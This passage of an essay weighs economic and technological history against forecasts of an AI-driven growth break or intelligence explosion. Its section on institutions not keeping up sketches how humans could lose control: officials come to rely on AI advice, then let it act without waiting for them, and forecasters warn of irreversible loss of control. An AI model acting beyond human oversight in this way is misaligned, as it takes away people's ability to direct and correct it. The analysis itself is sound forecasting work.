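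Garfinkel concludes that growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but that there is almost no evidence that this was part of a much older acceleration, so it could have been a single event. In a reply, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too poor to use, but he still preferred the theory of a smooth acceleration. He argued that explaining growth by separate eras takes more assumptions, and that growth after 1500, where the data are better, looks more like a continuous rise than a switch between two steady rates.

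Roodman tested the smooth version by fitting a model that allows for random shocks to 12,000 years of estimated world output. The model fits well and implies that output becomes infinite around 2047, give or take 16 years. But when Roodman fitted it only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the model's simulated histories. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high, and growth since 1990 has been surprisingly slow. The nineteenth century therefore looks like a real break, even though the model assumes no breaks.

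In a reply to *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman said he was open to the idea that growth speeds up in episodes, and thought it quite possible that the episodes were over. He added that a history of episodes does not rule out another. That seems right, and it limits what we can learn from the long record. The only well-measured growth break, the industrial one, shows that such breaks can happen but not how often, so whether AI will cause the next one depends on what AI can do.

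### How rare are sudden jumps?

Records of individual technologies are much better than those of ancient populations. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how AI Impacts searched 37 technological trends and found ten events in which some measure abruptly advanced by more than a century's worth of earlier progress. AI Impacts' *Historical Continuity of Progress* counts another 53 that were smaller or less certain. The group had offered money for examples, so its collection probably contains more jumps than a random sample of technologies would.

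Nuclear weapons are the most extreme case. Explosive power per kilogram had doubled less than twice in 1,100 years, then doubled more than eleven times with the first atomic bombs. At the old rate of roughly one doubling every 600 years, that increase would have taken about 7,000 years. But AI Impacts found no clear advance in how much explosive power a given sum of money could buy.

The figure of 7,000 years is also large in large part because explosives had improved so slowly before. The number of transistors on a chip was already doubling every two years, so eleven doublings would equal only 22 years of progress. AI has also been improving quickly, so even dramatic progress may not count as a jump of this kind. If AI began to improve ten times as fast, it would be nine years ahead of its old trend after one year, and would need 11 years to get a century ahead. An intelligence explosion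 could therefore be enormous without resembling the atomic bomb, which arrived in a single step.

A large jump in one technology does not necessarily speed up economic growth. The atomic bomb changed war and diplomacy, but world output did not start to double every few years. Jumps equal to a century or more of progress at a technology's earlier pace are rare, and sharp increases in the rate of economic growth are even rarer.

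### What electricity and computers did

Electricity and computers seem more like AI than the bomb does, because they improved many fields, including research. Yet American income per person has grown by roughly 2% a year since the late nineteenth century, a period that includes the arrival of both. Hanson notes that world growth was also fairly steady between 1950 and 2003, and that no particular technology noticeably changed it.

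Slow adoption is part of the reason, since factory owners took decades to reorganise around electric motors. Suppose electricity eventually made workers 50% more productive and the gain took 50 years to spread. That would add about 0.8 percentage points a year to growth during those years. Afterwards the economy would remain larger, but electricity would no longer speed up its growth.

Another reason Hanson gives is that improving one part of a large system brings smaller and smaller gains to the whole. In 2008 the computing power available for a given price was doubling every couple of years, but someone who used a computer for word processing and spreadsheets barely noticed. In rich countries, farming, energy, transport and construction each made up a small part of the economy, so even a spectacular advance in one of them could not improve the whole economy much.

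Steady growth can also hide how much these inventions achieved. Bloom and colleagues found that research keeps getting harder. Without new technologies, growth might therefore have fallen well below 2%, and electricity and then computers may have prevented that. On this view, AI could be as important as either and still leave growth at about its current rate, because it would replace the gains from computers as those run out.

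Electric light let scientists work in the evening, and computers did their calculations, but neither invention added researchers. People still had to choose the questions and make sense of the answers, and the number of researchers could grow only as fast as societies raised and trained them.

### Replacing the researcher

AI might remove that limit. Chan and colleagues report that in August 2026, AI systems did 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. These are the company's own figures, and AI presumably took over the work that was easiest to hand over first. Still, handing research to AI differs from giving a scientist a faster computer, because if the share reached 100%, a company could add researchers as quickly as it could add chips. That would restore Kremer's link between more output and more inventors,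 which broke when families became smaller.

Hanson makes a broader case that covers all work. He pictures jobs as a landscape and machines as a rising sea. So far the water has covered one low-lying area at a time, and the people who lost their work there could often move to better-paid work on higher ground. Mass-produced cars ruined saddle makers but raised the pay of car designers, because a good design now sold in far greater numbers. But if much of the remaining land is a wide plateau, one more small rise will flood most of it at once.

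If machines could do most of what people do at a lower price, economic growth would speed up. Companies could build machine workers much faster than families can raise children. The cost of an extra worker would fall with the cost of computing, which has long dropped faster than the economy has grown. A larger economy would also spend more on improving computers, which would make the next workers cheaper still. This break in growth could happen without an intelligence explosion, and the machines wouldn't need to be more intelligent than people.

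The plateau is doubtful because Hanson expected the first human-level machines to be simulations of human brains, which would be good and bad at roughly the same things as people. Today's AI is superhuman at some tasks and poor at others, so it may keep taking over a few tasks at a time. People would then move to the tasks AI did badly, and those tasks would hold back the rest, like the weak links Jones and Tonetti describe. AI's effect would then resemble electricity's, but happen faster.

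Past inventions suggest that this more ordinary outcome is likelier, because nearly every important one has fitted the growth trend of its time. But none of them could do a researcher's whole job, so they are a poor guide to one that could. Present AI is a better guide, and its uneven abilities suggest that the old pattern will continue, though the rise from 1% to 26% in five months suggests that it may not. If that rise extends to the tasks people now find hardest to hand over, electricity will no longer be a useful comparison.

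### When institutions cannot keep up

A trend break in AI could end human direction even if no machine tried to take over. Suppose a government needs three years to notice a problem, pass a law and start enforcing it. If technology advances ten times as fast as it does now, the law will be out of date by the equivalent of 30 years at the current pace. American courts already apply a 1996 law to today's social media. The country has coped with that, but people have had three decades to see the problems and argue about them.

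*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that self-improvement could also take away the chance to learn from smaller mistakes. If each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, its failures warn people about the next. But if the steps become much larger, society may skip the models that would have caused moderate harm and face its first serious problem with a system that is already very powerful.

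Acceleration would also make it hard to decide when to act. In a model of Bostrom's that Thorstad criticises as far too ambitious, a machine's intelligence doubles in seven and a half months and grows a thousandfold within 18. A government that waited for the first doubling before acting would have about ten months to prepare for the rest. Its officials might turn to AI for advice because nothing else was fast enough, and later let it act without waiting for them. Each step would be reasonable on its own, but people could still end up with little say.

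The history of nuclear weapons gives some reason for hope. Ulam recalls that after the Second World War von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost at once, but he was wrong. Governments found ways to live with the bomb, although the United States and the Soviet Union didn't agree to stop testing in the atmosphere until 1963, 18 years after the war ended. If weapons had developed ten times as fast, governments would have had less than two years to adapt to the same changes.

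The pace of AI also depends partly on human choices. Companies decide how much of their research to automate and when to release a model, and governments can write rules in advance that take effect once AI reaches a certain ability. Vinge thought competition would defeat any such restraint, because whoever held back would let someone else get there first. That problem is serious when rivals cannot check on one another, but less so when they can, because a company or country gives up much less by slowing down if it can see its competitors doing the same.

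### What forecasters expected in late 2026

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues published a warning about an intelligence explosion. *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that in one scenario, a year's worth of AI advances takes a matter of weeks. Chan and colleagues caution that once such a process begins, "the window for action may close", and ask for ways to pause or slow the automation of AI research. They also say that an explosion is far from certain, because shortages of computing power, diminishing returns or slow training runs could prevent it.

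Christiano went further the same month, warning of a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Such a loss would permanently end human direction, and it could happen before AI had visibly affected economic growth.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. That progress is weaker evidence about fields where computers cannot check the answers.

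The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate on 27 November, which Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, little more than two years after the debate. Erdil thought full automation was as likely to come after 2040 as before it.

These forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, so they do not contradict economists such as Charles Jones who expect only modest effects on growth in the medium term. AI could outperform experts by 2030 while hospitals, factories and governments took another decade or more to make full use of it. The trend break would then come years before any growth break. Someone who looked only at economic figures might conclude in 2032 that nothing unusual had happened, even if AI was already making decisions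 that people could no longer check.

Predicted dates for the turning point have a mixed record. Good guessed that the first really useful artificial brain would arrive by 1989, and Hanson's preferred model had a new era beginning by 1996, but neither happened. Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he could still turn out to be right. This record makes a wide spread of dates, such as Erdil's, easier to defend than a confident forecast of any single year.
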